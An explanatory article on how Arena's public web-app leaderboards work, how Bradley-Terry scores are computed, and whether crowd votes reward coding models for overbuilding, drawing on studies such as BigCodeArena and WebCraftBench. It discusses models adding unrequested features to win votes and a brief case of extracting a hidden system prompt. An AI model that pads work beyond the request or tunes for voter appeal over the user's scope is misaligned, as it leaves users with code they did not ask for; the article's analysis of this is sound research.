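# How public voting leaderboards reward elaborate code and web apps

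## How public voting leaderboards for web apps work

Public voting leaderboards rank AI models by what ordinary users prefer. A visitor to a website types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. A statistical model then turns many thousands of these votes into a ranking. The most prominent site of this kind is Arena, which began as an academic project and now covers text, images, video and code. Since December 2024 it has also ranked models on web development, where the two answers are working web apps that the visitor can click through before voting.

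Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Arena as Chatbot Arena in April 2023 under LMSYS, a research collective. It got its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and later became a company called LMArena (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). On 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users, it shortened its name to Arena.

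Arena's first ranking for web apps, WebDev Arena, opened in December 2024 and used the same method as its chat ranking. Willison (2024), in *WebDev Arena*, a weblog note from that month, pointed out that the board was really a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three common tools for building web interfaces. Code Arena replaced it on 12 November 2025. Models had previously written a single file in one go, but in Code Arena they work in steps, creating and editing files with software tools. Arena carried over no old votes because the scoring system and the environment had both changed. The new board grew from 95,449 votes on 34 models in LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), dated 9 January, to 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June, according to Arena (2026).

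### A battle from prompt to vote

Each comparison, called a battle, starts with a user's request. Arena's own example for Code Arena is "Build a markdown editor with dark mode." The site picks two models, hides their names until after the vote, and gives both the same request along with some standing instructions. Each model plans the app, writes the files and revises them, while the site shows the app running next to its source code. The user tries both apps and votes for one of them. The original Chatbot Arena also let users choose "tie" or "both are bad", and WebDev Arena kept these options.

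*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains why the site asks voters to choose between two answers instead of giving marks out of ten. It is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and much easier to ask them which answer is better. However, a vote doesn't record the voter's reason. Arena expects voters in Code Arena to weigh whether the app works, is easy to use and matches the request, as well as its "design, taste, and aesthetics". The WebDev board then reports one overall score, in which a vote for the app with fewer bugs counts the same as a vote for the app with nicer colours.

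In Arena's analysis of the original WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties, compared with 35% in chat. The WebDev figure includes the 18% of votes that were "both bad", which leaves roughly 8% for pairs that the voter found about equally good. The "both bad" votes often went to apps that failed to run because the model had imported a library that does not exist or written code that would not compile.

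Arena also discards some votes. Many WebDev Arena users clicked one of the example prompts on the front page, and when Arena removed the duplicates, the vote count fell from 103,096 to 61,473. The ranking barely changed, though a few models swapped places. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists two more filters, one for conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity and one for users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

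### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be a poor ranking, because a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each model one strength, $\xi$, and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

If the strengths are equal, A's chance of winning is one half. If A is stronger, the exponent is negative and the chance rises towards one. A computer searches for the strengths that make the users' actual votes most probable. As a result, a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so the fit also gives extra weight to the rarer pairings.

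The method resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, which Arena also used in its early tables. An Elo rating changes after each game, which suits players who improve or decline. A released model normally stays the same, so Arena can fit all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to this method because it gives better estimates.

A single score per model is a strong simplification because it averages over whatever mix of tasks users happened to send. When Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven kinds of task, the ranking of the models changed from one kind to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High looked strongest in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark in marketing sites and consumer products. In theory, the error margins stay valid even when the scoring formula is only approximately right, but the overall score may not match the results for any one kind of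 task.

The formula fixes only differences. Add 100 to every strength and no prediction changes, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the unit. Arena publishes scores on an Elo-like scale, and the usual Elo scale lets 400 points stand for odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

This is the first formula with $S = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi + c$, or about 174 points for each unit of $\xi$. CodeSOTA's *AI Code Arena* (2026), a third-party site, converts a gap of 181 points between two coding models to a win rate of roughly 75%, and the 400-point formula gives 74%. This only weakly confirms the 400-point convention, since CodeSOTA may have assumed it. All the conversions below assume it too.

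On the WebDev board for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1824 points and OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra was fifth with 1766. Dividing the 58-point gap by 400 gives 0.145, and $10^{-0.145}$ is about 0.716, so the leader's chance of a win is $1/1.716$, or about 58%, counting a tie as half a win. (The match between 58 points and 58% is a coincidence.) The fifth-placed model would still take about 42 of every 100 battles between the two, so the difference in quality is smaller than their ranks may suggest.

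The tables print a margin beside each score, here 1824 ±16 and 1766 ±15. These margins are confidence intervals, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the program behind the boards, computes at the 95% level in its published example. If the votes were collected afresh many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score. Treating the two errors as independent, which is only roughly true, the 58-point gap could be anywhere from about 36 to 80 points. That corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning 55 to 61 of every 100 matchups. Margins shrink as votes accumulate. Claude Fable 5.2 had 2,042 votes that week, while an Alibaba model in twentieth place had 25,449 and a margin of ±6.

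IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) has the standings for the following week, 23 to 29 November:

| Model | Developer | 16–22 November | 23–29 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | Anthropic | 1st, 1824 ±16 | 1st, 1822 ±15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | Anthropic | 2nd, 1819 ±11 | 2nd, 1820 ±11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (xHigh) | Anthropic | 3rd, 1772 ±9 | 3rd, 1773 ±9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 4th, 1769 ±15 | 4th, 1769 ±15 |
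| GPT 6.2 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 5th, 1766 ±15 | 7th, 1761 ±14 |
| GPT 6 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 7th, 1764 ±8 | 6th, 1764 ±8 |
| Qwen4 Max (xHigh) | Alibaba | 9th, 1751 ±16 | 9th, 1752 ±16 |
| Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902) | Alibaba | 20th, 1674 ±6 | 20th, 1673 ±6 |
| Mimo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 30th, 1638 ±7 | 30th, 1637 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much computation the model uses on a task. GPT 6.2 Astra fell two places in a week because its score dropped by 5 points, but that is only a third of its margin of error, so the drop is not meaningful. The top two models are effectively tied for the same reason. LMArena accounted for this uncertainty in its January table by showing a range of ranks. For example, a model scoring 1481 ±17 could rank anywhere from second to fifth.

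A confidence interval accounts for chance in which users voted and which pairs of models they saw, but not for why they voted as they did. If voters reliably prefer apps with more animation, ten times as many votes will measure that preference more precisely but won't remove its effect on the score.

### The coding category and the WebDev board

People often confuse two of Arena's rankings. The coding category is part of the text board and covers ordinary chat battles in which the request concerns code, so the voter reads two written answers. The WebDev board comes from Code Arena, where the voter uses two apps. Even the research institute Epoch AI mixes them up. Its *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the coding category as the former WebDev Arena, now part of the text board. But according to Arena's changelog, the company was already refining the coding category in October 2025, a month before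 it moved the separate WebDev ranking to Code Arena. Arena also has a newer ranking, the *Coding Index* (2026), which it computes from signals in long working sessions with coding agents, such as whether the task got done and whether the user praised or complained, rather than from battles.

Scores from different boards cannot be compared directly, but the gaps within each board can, because a gap corresponds to a win rate. The gaps differed widely in the tables for 5 to 11 October 2026, when IT之家 (2026) printed both boards. In the coding category, the first model had 1562 points and the thirtieth had 1523. With a lead of 39 points, the first model would win only about 56 of 100 battles against the thirtieth. On the WebDev board, the first model had 1813 points and the nineteenth had 1629, with the twentieth at most a few points lower. The first model therefore led the twentieth by about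 185 points and would win about 74 of 100 battles against it.

The same models appear on both lists. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leader by 22 points in the coding category and by 159 on the WebDev board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the coding category but came ninth in WebDev, 135 points behind the leader.

Differences in skill may well explain part of the wider gaps between models on Code Arena. People who read code in a chat window usually do not run it, so they can miss bugs, and two answers of unequal quality can look alike. In an app, they can see that a button does not work. Models on Code Arena also have to handle several files and correct their own mistakes, and small differences in ability may add up over many steps. On the text board, Arena's correction for length and formatting, called style control, may narrow the gaps a little further.

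Visible polish would widen the gaps in the same way. App voters immediately see colour, layout, animation and the number of things to click, few of which appear in a chat window. In the October table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1774 at its "xHigh" setting and 1715 at "High", a gain of 59 points with more computation. In the coding category, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2 points from its "High" setting. The comparison is loose because the models and the steps in effort differ. Still, Sonnet's extra computation in WebDev could have gone into removing bugs or adding polish, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. A wide spread is evidence that voters agree on which app is better, but not of why they prefer it.

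### Overbuilding

Overbuilding means delivering more features, code or machinery than the request calls for. In a request that Arena published, a Code Arena user asked for a page that plots a function with its first and second derivatives, offers a few presets, accepts the user's own formula and has a point to drag along the graph. The user added, "make it simple and easy to use". If a model delivered all of that plus user accounts, a database of saved graphs, a choice of colour themes and an animated welcome page, those additions would be overbuilding. A long program is not overbuilt if the request needs a long program, as when another user asked for a Windows 95 desktop with movable windows, a start menu and a taskbar clock.

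Voters see an app's extra features but never have to maintain its code, so their votes may favour elaborate apps over apps that do only what the user asked. If so, developers who tune their models for these rankings may also be teaching coding agents, which write and change software for users, to overbuild in everyday work.

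## What the voter sees and what the prompt leaves open

A request on a web app leaderboard usually names an app and gives few details, so the model makes most of the decisions. The voter judges those decisions by using the app. Arena has published more about this process for the original WebDev Arena than for Code Arena, so the older site is the better place to start.

### Short requests

A typical request on WebDev Arena is "Build a basic chess game", one of Arena's own examples. When Arena measured the requests, the median length was 11 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly eight words. Three quarters had 29 tokens or fewer. The mean was 155 only because a few users pasted in very long texts, one of them 269,157 tokens long.

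Arena sorted the requests into eleven broad types. The largest were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and clones of existing products (11.6%). Among the sample requests on the front page, the most popular were a clone of the code editors VS Code and Cursor (4,189 times), a clone of WhatsApp (3,385) and a game of chess (3,154).

When Arena removed the repeated samples, which made up 40% of the votes, the order of the models hardly changed, but the gaps between them shrank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o fell from 399 points to 347. Arena attributes this to having fewer votes, but the strongest models may also have been further ahead on the samples than on requests that users wrote themselves. Arena did not say whether it removed the samples before measuring the length of requests. If it didn't, the requests that users wrote themselves were probably somewhat longer than the median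 suggests.

### The hidden instructions

WebDev Arena added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the user, to every request. The prompt described the model as "an expert frontend React engineer who is also a great UI/UX designer" (someone who plans how software looks and how people use it) and included a promise of a $1 million tip for good work. The model had to write a standalone, interactive React component in a single file, with a consistent colour palette and everything spaced out "nicely".

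Only one line in the prompt limited what the app could contain, by allowing a charting library "ONLY IF the user asks for a dashboard, graph or chart". The other prohibitions, such as those on arbitrary sizes and on editing the project's dependency files, covered how to write the code. The prompt had no instruction to stop once the model had built what the user asked for. The one-file rule kept the structure simple but still allowed many features.

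These instructions could also override the user's. Willison began a request with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript" and described a small tool for listing the headings in a web page. Both models built React apps anyway, so he couldn't vote for the simpler version he had asked for. He then asked for a page that displayed the full system prompt, and both apps printed the same text. This was a single trial, but any model that followed Arena's instructions would have used React.

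### The output format and failed apps

Arena also required models to return their code in a fixed format, with separate fields for a plan, a title, the software packages to install and the code itself. This made it easier to install and run the apps automatically. Each app ran in a sandbox, a small virtual machine that isolated it from other apps and from Arena's own systems.

To find out whether the format affected the rankings, Arena ran four models both with and without it:

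| Model | Score with fixed format | Score without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1037 | 1126 | 88.76 |
| o3-mini | 1106 | 1130 | 24.12 |
| o3-mini-high | 1153 | 1169 | 16.08 |
| o1 | 1053 | 1066 | 12.98 |

All four scored higher without the format. Arena's text gives the smallest gain as 12.98 points in one sentence and 16.08 in another. The scores support 12.98, which is o1's gain. Arena also calls every gain statistically significant, but o1's is doubtful. If the errors in its two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, more than the gain.

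Gemini's 89-point gain is much too large to be chance. On the usual 400-point scale, it means that the model without the format would beat the same model with it about 62.5% of the time. The gain came entirely from a change in the set-up, and it is larger than the 58 points between first and fifth place on the November 2026 board. The scores don't show whether the version without the format produced fewer bugs or more elaborate apps.

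Voters on WebDev Arena also found it easier to choose than voters in chat, where 16% of the votes went to pairs that seemed equally good, about twice the WebDev share. "Both bad" votes were slightly rarer in chat, also at 16%. (These two chat figures add up to 32%, so the 35% that Arena gives for all chat ties must come from a different count or contain an error.)

The "both bad" votes for apps that failed to run are one way voters can penalise overbuilding. Each extra library or feature is one more thing that can break, so a model that adds too many may lose the battle.

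### What Code Arena changed

Models on Code Arena work in steps and can run commands, so they can correct mistakes that would have ruined an app on the older site. Arena planned to add multi-file apps later, and on 26 February 2026 it split the WebDev ranking into two categories, one for single-file HTML pages and one for multi-file React apps.

In July 2026 Arena added databases, user logins, connections to outside services and web search, so a model can now add far more to an app than the one-file rule allowed. Arena advises users who want these features to ask for a full-stack app (one with a server and a database) or to name a feature, such as a login.

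The mix of requests is also shifting from games and simulations toward marketing sites, data tools and consumer apps. Arena found that about 29% of Code Arena prompts asked for something modelled on a known product or website and about 15.3% asked for simulations, though one prompt can belong to several categories.

Arena's launch post for Code Arena lists the model's tools but not its standing instructions, so it is unclear whether models are still told to act as great designers. Epoch AI reproduces the old WebDev Arena prompt and says every model receives it. This is weak evidence that the prompt is still in use, because Epoch AI confuses the WebDev board with the text board's coding category on the same page.

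The voting buttons appear only after the user has opened the previews of both apps, but opening the code is optional. In *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, Arena simply tells users to vote for the response "you prefer". In *How It Works*, it tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

Arena also expects voters to consider how well an app matches the request, and a voter who does could mark an app down for unrequested features. But each vote is a single choice between two apps, so that objection would have to outweigh everything the voter liked about the app.

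### Why working extras cost nothing

In ordinary software work, extra code makes more work for people. A developer who adds a feature to an existing program has to make it fit the code already there, and may break something. A colleague then reviews the diff, a line-by-line list of what changed, and a 1,000-line diff takes much longer to read than a 100-line one. Afterwards somebody has to keep the feature working for as long as the program is in use. Teams often write down what a change should include, partly to avoid building things that nobody needs.

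Code Arena's voters face almost none of these problems. The models build a new app from the request, so there is no older code to damage and no diff to review. Voters can close the app after voting and never have to maintain it. An eight-word request rarely sets a written scope that an extra feature could violate. Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and many of them would have trouble judging the code even if they opened it.

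Voters also spend little time on a battle compared with the life of a program. To keep quality high, the dataset of Code Arena votes in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes only battles in which the user spent between one and ten minutes with the apps. Even these more careful voters decided too early to discover that an app was hard to maintain.

Users can get some sense of how hard an app's code is to change, because they can ask for changes before they vote and the same two models make them. If the code has become so tangled that the model can't change the app without breaking it, the user will notice. But because the model does the editing, the user notices the extra work only if it causes delays or bugs.

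The scoring does not make up for this either. Arena publishes style-controlled versions of its text, vision, search and document rankings, but not of its WebDev ranking. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), an outside review, rated WebDev Arena the most realistic of the technical-help tests it compared. It also noted that the site did not explicitly penalize unclear output or directly measure efficiency, so clarity and efficiency could affect the ranking only through voters' preferences.

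Other Arena products come closer to ordinary programming. According to LMArena's *Code Editing in Copilot Arena*, users highlighted some of their own code, described a change and voted between two diffs, where an oversized change would have been obvious. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since 26 August 2026, Agent Mode, a separate product, has been able to work on users' GitHub repositories (stored software projects) and show them a diff. Agent Mode has its own leaderboard, so the argument that voters don't see the downsides of elaborate code applies to the WebDev board and not to everything Arena runs.

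This means only that an extra feature doesn't hurt a model in the vote as long as it works and doesn't make the app slower, more confusing or less attractive. Whether voters reward such features depends on their tastes.

### When the user wants the extras

The extra features may also be what the user wanted. Someone who types five words leaves the model to decide how many features the app should have. If the model adds something useful that the user had not thought of, a vote for the fuller app accurately records the user's preference. Calling the app overbuilt would then assume a limit that the user never set.

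This argument is strongest for clones. "Make me a clone of WhatsApp Chat App" sets a scope by naming a product with many features. A model with a few minutes to build it will almost certainly leave some out, so adding more of them will usually bring the app closer to the request. The same is true of many of the 29% of Code Arena requests that refer to a known product or design.

The argument is weaker when the user sets a limit, even one as vague as "basic". The user who wanted to plot derivatives asked for a simple page that fitted on the screen without scrolling, and extra panels would have gone against that request. Even where users enjoy the extras, many are probably trying out models and don't need the app, so their enjoyment is poor evidence that they would want the same features in a program they had to maintain.

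### An invented battle over chess

Suppose a user types "Build a basic chess game". Model A writes a 400-line app that highlights legal moves, handles captures, detects checkmate and has a new-game button. Model B writes a 1,500-line app with the same features plus a computer opponent, a clock, a list of past moves, five colour themes and animated captures. Both apps work. The user plays a few moves in each and votes for B after three minutes. The extra 1,100 lines did not count against B because the user never looked at the code.

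Small changes to the example could change the result. If B's computer opponent freezes on the fourth move, the user will probably vote for A, and B will have lost because of its extra feature. If the user is a student who wants to learn from the code, A's shorter program may be the better answer. But if the user has nobody to play against, B's computer opponent may be the most useful part of either app, and the user never meant "basic" to rule it out.

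The user may also miss a fault. Suppose A allows en passant, a rare pawn capture, and B does not. The rule is unlikely to come up in three minutes, while the user sees the colour themes immediately, so B may win even though A is the more correct version of the game the user asked for.

Now suppose that 100 users see this pair and 60 vote for B. If the two models met only each other and always built apps like these, B's lead on the 400-point scale would be

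$$400 \log_{10}\frac{60}{40} \approx 70 \text{ points.}$$

The lead would be 70 points whether those 60 people needed a computer opponent or just liked the animations.

A more detailed request would settle some of this. In one that Arena has published, the user wanted a chess game to highlight legal moves, handle captures, detect check and checkmate, list past moves and offer an optional computer opponent. By that list, A's app is incomplete, and only B's clock, themes and animations are extras. Comparing votes on detailed requests with votes on very short ones would help show whether voters penalise extras when they have set the scope themselves. Arena's seven categories don't allow this comparison, because they sort requests by subject and not by how much the user specified.

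## Which qualities win votes

Voters who use an app can judge its features, its looks and whether it works, but not the length of code they never open. If longer programs win more often, the extra code must add something voters notice, such as more features or fewer failures.

Arena's votes don't come with reasons, so researchers have to infer them by comparing winning and losing answers. Arena's own researchers tried this on chat answers in 2024.

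### Length and formatting in chat

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examines why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, placed surprisingly high in the chat ranking while Anthropic's Claude placed lower than people's experience with it suggested. The researchers suspected that voters were responding partly to the length of the answers and to markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Their correction, style control, estimates how much these features affect votes and removes that effect from the scores.

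Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, the chance of a win becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_L L + \gamma_F F)}}$$

Here $L$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's in that battle, and $F$ is how much more formatting it has. The two $\gamma$ values are the same for every model and measure how strongly length and formatting influence votes. If both are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the $\gamma$ values and the models' strengths together.

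The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because strength stays the same from battle to battle, while answer length varies. If A beats B more often in the battles where A writes more, the fit attributes the difference to length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B are equally strong but A always writes longer answers, and that the fit estimates from other battles that this much extra length adds $\gamma_L L = 0.2$ to the log-odds of winning. A will win about 55% of its battles with B. The ordinary rating model would give A a lead of about 35 points, while style control would give it no lead.

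When LMSYS applied the correction, the ranking changed, and the researchers concluded that style had a "strong effect" on it. This doesn't prove that length itself won the votes, because a longer answer may also be more complete. In that case, the correction removes credit the model deserved.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji count and emotional tone, which they graded in five steps from very negative to very positive. They acknowledged a similar weakness, since cheerful answers may also be better for other reasons. They planned to add the new correction to every leaderboard category.

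Arena still maintains style control for chat. In the forum thread *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the public copy of the style-controlled text table lacked a recent Gemini model, and a maintainer updated it by hand.

The WebDev board has no similar correction, and one would be hard to design. Headings and bold text are mostly presentation in a chat answer, but an app's layout is part of the product. Someone who asks for a marketing page wants it to look good, so correcting for visual polish would remove some of the quality they asked for. Correcting for code length would also penalize programs that are longer because they handle more errors. Without changing any scores, Arena could still estimate whether longer or more polished apps win more often.

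### What users did on BigCodeArena

*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin et al., 2025) describes a public site that follows Chatbot Arena's method but lets users run the code, try out the result and edit the program before they vote. In the five months from February 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations where the code had run and there were at least two exchanges. Web design made up about 36% of the requests, and the rest included games, data analysis and algorithm problems. The site showed the two answers only when both programs had finished running, so users couldn't favour a model for being faster.

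Voters could also mark which answer was better on correctness, efficiency, explanation, maintainability and design, but this was optional. The rankings that Zhuo and colleagues published use only the overall vote. Their breakdowns by model, programming language, environment and topic do not show how often votes were decided by maintainability, the quality that Code Arena's single vote is least likely to capture.

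The records of what users did with the apps are more informative. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Users spent an average of 32 seconds on React apps, the most common kind, clicking about six times and pressing about twelve keys. That is long enough to notice a dead button or an ugly page, but usually too short to find out that the app loses saved data or gives a wrong answer in an unusual case. These times cover only the use of the app, so users who also read the code took longer to decide.

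The researchers also read conversations and noticed that most users spent their later turns asking for more features. One user asked for an event planner, tested whether the form could create an event, then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours.

Users' requests for additions may be the best sign in the data that they want more than a minimal app, and a model that had anticipated those requests might have won more votes. But a model that built the additions after users asked for them was not overbuilding. The first versions may also have been too thin.

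Quick votes were not necessarily careless. Zhuo and colleagues gave 470 of the conversations to two programmers with more than five years' experience, who ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. The programmers agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%).

However, the site's voters were not a random sample of the public, because the researchers had recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to add to the data. Like the voters, the experts judged finished programs and did not have to maintain them. The experts' agreement with the voters shows that the votes fairly reflected how good the programs seemed in use, but not how good the code was.

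### Whether seeing the program run changes the vote

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people judge code more reliably when they can run it, but they tested this idea on AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict each vote as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Each model did this once from the code alone and once with the program's output and screenshots as well. The percentages of correct predictions for four of the judges were:

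| Judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 model judges predicted votes better when they also saw the results of running the code. The screenshots evidently gave them information about the votes that they could not get from the code, as one would expect if people vote on what they see. But the gains were moderate, and the judges may have been bad at imagining what the code would do. Even the best judge was wrong about a third of the time, and the best vote predictors since then are only about 70% accurate.

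The researchers told the judges to check mainly whether a program had every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality", which may have lowered these figures. A judge that followed this rule would mark an app down for extras, making its predictions worse if voters like extras. The researchers did not test the judges without this rule.

The same researchers gave almost the opposite advice for AutoCodeArena, a separate benchmark in which an AI judge replaces human voters. The judge must ignore how many outside libraries a program needs and, for web development, give the most weight to appearance and ease of use. A model could therefore add a large library for one animation without being penalized. These rules show what the researchers assumed about users, not how users voted.

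### Why close results say little about taste

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed the BigCodeArena votes again to find out how many votes it takes to tell two models apart. Lee drops the ties and calls the share of the remaining votes that go to one model $p$. The margin $\delta$ is the distance of $p$ from one half, so a model that wins 60% of the votes has a margin of 0.10. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

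$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

votes. A 60% win rate takes about 263 votes to detect, and a 55% win rate takes about 1,050. Halving the margin makes the required number of votes four times as large.

Lee found that 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those 27 was 0.049, so in a typical close pair the better model won about 55 of every 100 decided votes. By the formula, detecting a margin of that size takes about 1,100 votes, although Lee gives 1,364. BigCodeArena collected only about 105 votes per pair on average, if ten models make 45 pairs.

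However, ten models can form at most 45 pairs, and Lee does not explain the count of 66, so the 41% is doubtful. Lee also contrasts it with 17.6% for Chatbot Arena and concludes that code is especially hard to judge, but the two figures use different cut-offs. The Chatbot Arena figure covers pairs with at least 200 decided votes, while the BigCodeArena figure covers pairs with at least ten, where a result of six to four already counts as close.

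The votes separate many of these models only weakly, but voters could still have clear preferences. Suppose every voter always chose the app with more features, and each of two models built that app half the time. The models would tie at 50%, even though the number of features had decided every vote. To find out what voters like, researchers have to compare winning apps with losing apps, not just one model with another.

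### Whether votes follow working software

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by testing apps as software and then checking whether people had voted for the apps that scored higher. Most of the researchers work at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They first insert counters into an app's JavaScript to record which parts of the code run. An AI agent then uses the app as a software tester would, for up to 100 steps. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the parts that haven't run and suggests what to try next.

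AI judges then score the app on appearance, usability and how well it matches the request, each worth a third of the total. They judge appearance from up to five screenshots, usability from the record of the agent's session, and the match with the request using a checklist that the researchers prepared from the user's words. A feature earns credit only if the agent's session shows that it worked, so code for a feature that nobody can reach earns nothing.

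The votes came from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they thought careless, and two more people checked a random fifth of them. The score picked the same app as the corrected vote in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%. Agreement rose with the difference between the two apps' scores, which Liu and colleagues measure in standardised units:

| Difference in score | Pairs | Score and vote agreed |
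|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 48 (74%) |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 82 | 71 (87%) |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 49 (98%) |

These results suggest that voters reward more than appearance. Two thirds of the score depends on whether the app is usable and does what the user asked, so a good-looking app that failed on both would usually get the lower score. If voters had ignored those qualities, the score would probably have matched their votes less often.

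The 85% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because annotators corrected some of the votes. Liu and colleagues do not report how many votes they changed. A reviewer would probably correct a hasty vote for an attractive app that didn't work, so the 85% measures agreement with people who took care. Agreement with the original votes could well have been lower.

Looks also account for more of the agreement than their one-third share might suggest. Among individual apps, appearance correlated with usability at 0.36 and with the match to the request at 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A voter who cared only about looks would therefore still agree with the combined score fairly often. Liu and colleagues report agreement only for the combined score, so it is unclear how well each part alone would have predicted the votes.

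They also compared their ranking of 17 models with the public Code Arena ranking of 10 September 2026, which doesn't depend on the annotators' corrections. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. But strong models tend to do well at everything. The correlation between appearance and usability across models was 0.85, so a ranking based on either one would probably resemble Code Arena's.

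The one large disagreement among the 50 pairs with a clear difference in score was over a request for a Sudoku game. One app had a polished page but crashed when the user started to play, and the other looked plain but worked. The human vote went to the app that crashed, even after the review. The reason isn't clear from the vote, but the choice fits a remark by Alibaba's Qwen team that annotators tend to favour impressive pages that are broken.

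High checklist scores help explain why appearance might still decide many battles between good models. The 17 models satisfied about 94% of the checklist items on average, and even the weakest satisfied between 87% and 90%, depending on the type of item. Average appearance scores ranged from 32 to 59 out of 100, though the two scales measure different things, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable. If both apps do nearly everything the user asked, the voter has to choose on some other basis, most likely looks, ease of use or unrequested features.

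The benchmark can't show which of these it is. An unrequested feature adds nothing to the checklist score, and it affects the other two scores only if it changes how good the app looks or how easy it is to use. The amount of code doesn't affect the score, so a 1,500-line app gets the same score as a 400-line app that looks and behaves the same.

### Programmers voting in their own editors

Programmers see the code itself when they vote in Copilot Arena, an extension for the popular code editor Visual Studio Code (AIhub, *Copilot Arena*, 2025). The extension suggests code from two models as a programmer works, and the programmer's choices between them feed a leaderboard. By April 2025 more than 11,000 people had downloaded the extension, and it had collected over 25,000 of these comparisons.

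Unlike Code Arena's voters, these programmers have to deal with any extra code, because the suggestion they accept goes into a file they are already working on.

The comparison between the WebDev board and Copilot Arena has limits, because completing a few lines of code leaves little room for overbuilding. A model that ranks high on the WebDev board and low in Copilot Arena might be winning app votes through polish, or it might just be bad at short completions.

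Outside researchers have little data for testing which qualities win votes in Copilot Arena. Zhuo and colleagues list only 114 publicly available comparisons from it. By Lee's formula, that is enough to reliably detect a preference, such as one for the shorter of two suggestions, only if voters choose that option at least about 65% of the time.

### Code length and number of features

None of these studies measures whether web apps with longer code, longer pages or more features win more votes, so the evidence that public voting rewards overbuilding is still indirect. Users of BigCodeArena often asked for more features and usually tried an app for less than a minute, but neither fact shows that the app with more features won.

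Researchers could test the link with the method that LMSYS used for chat. The formula would need one term for the difference in code length and separate terms for the number of requested and unrequested features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_C C + \gamma_R R + \gamma_U U)}}$$

Here $C$ is how much longer A's code is, $R$ is how many more requested features it has and $U$ is how many more unrequested features it has, counting only features that work. A positive $\gamma_R$ would just mean that voters like apps that do what they asked for. A positive $\gamma_U$ would mean that they also reward extras, as the overbuilding argument requires. If $\gamma_C$ were near zero, code length would matter only through the features it produces. If it were negative, voters would be penalising longer programs for some other reason, perhaps slowness or bugs.

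There may already be enough public data for a first test of whether voters prefer the fuller app. If about 36% of BigCodeArena's 4,731 votes are on web design, that is roughly 1,700 votes, which by Lee's formula is enough to detect a preference if the fuller app won at least 54% of the time. WebDev Arena has about 10,500 public comparisons, by Zhuo and colleagues' count, which is enough to detect an even smaller preference. These are best cases, because ties and the need to estimate several effects at once would reduce the effective number of votes. Somebody would also have to decide which features each request had asked for, which is often a matter of opinion when the request is only eight words long.

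Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the cause. A model that adds a computer opponent to a chess game may also have coded the rules for the pieces better, and the fit could attribute votes that were due to the rules to the computer opponent.

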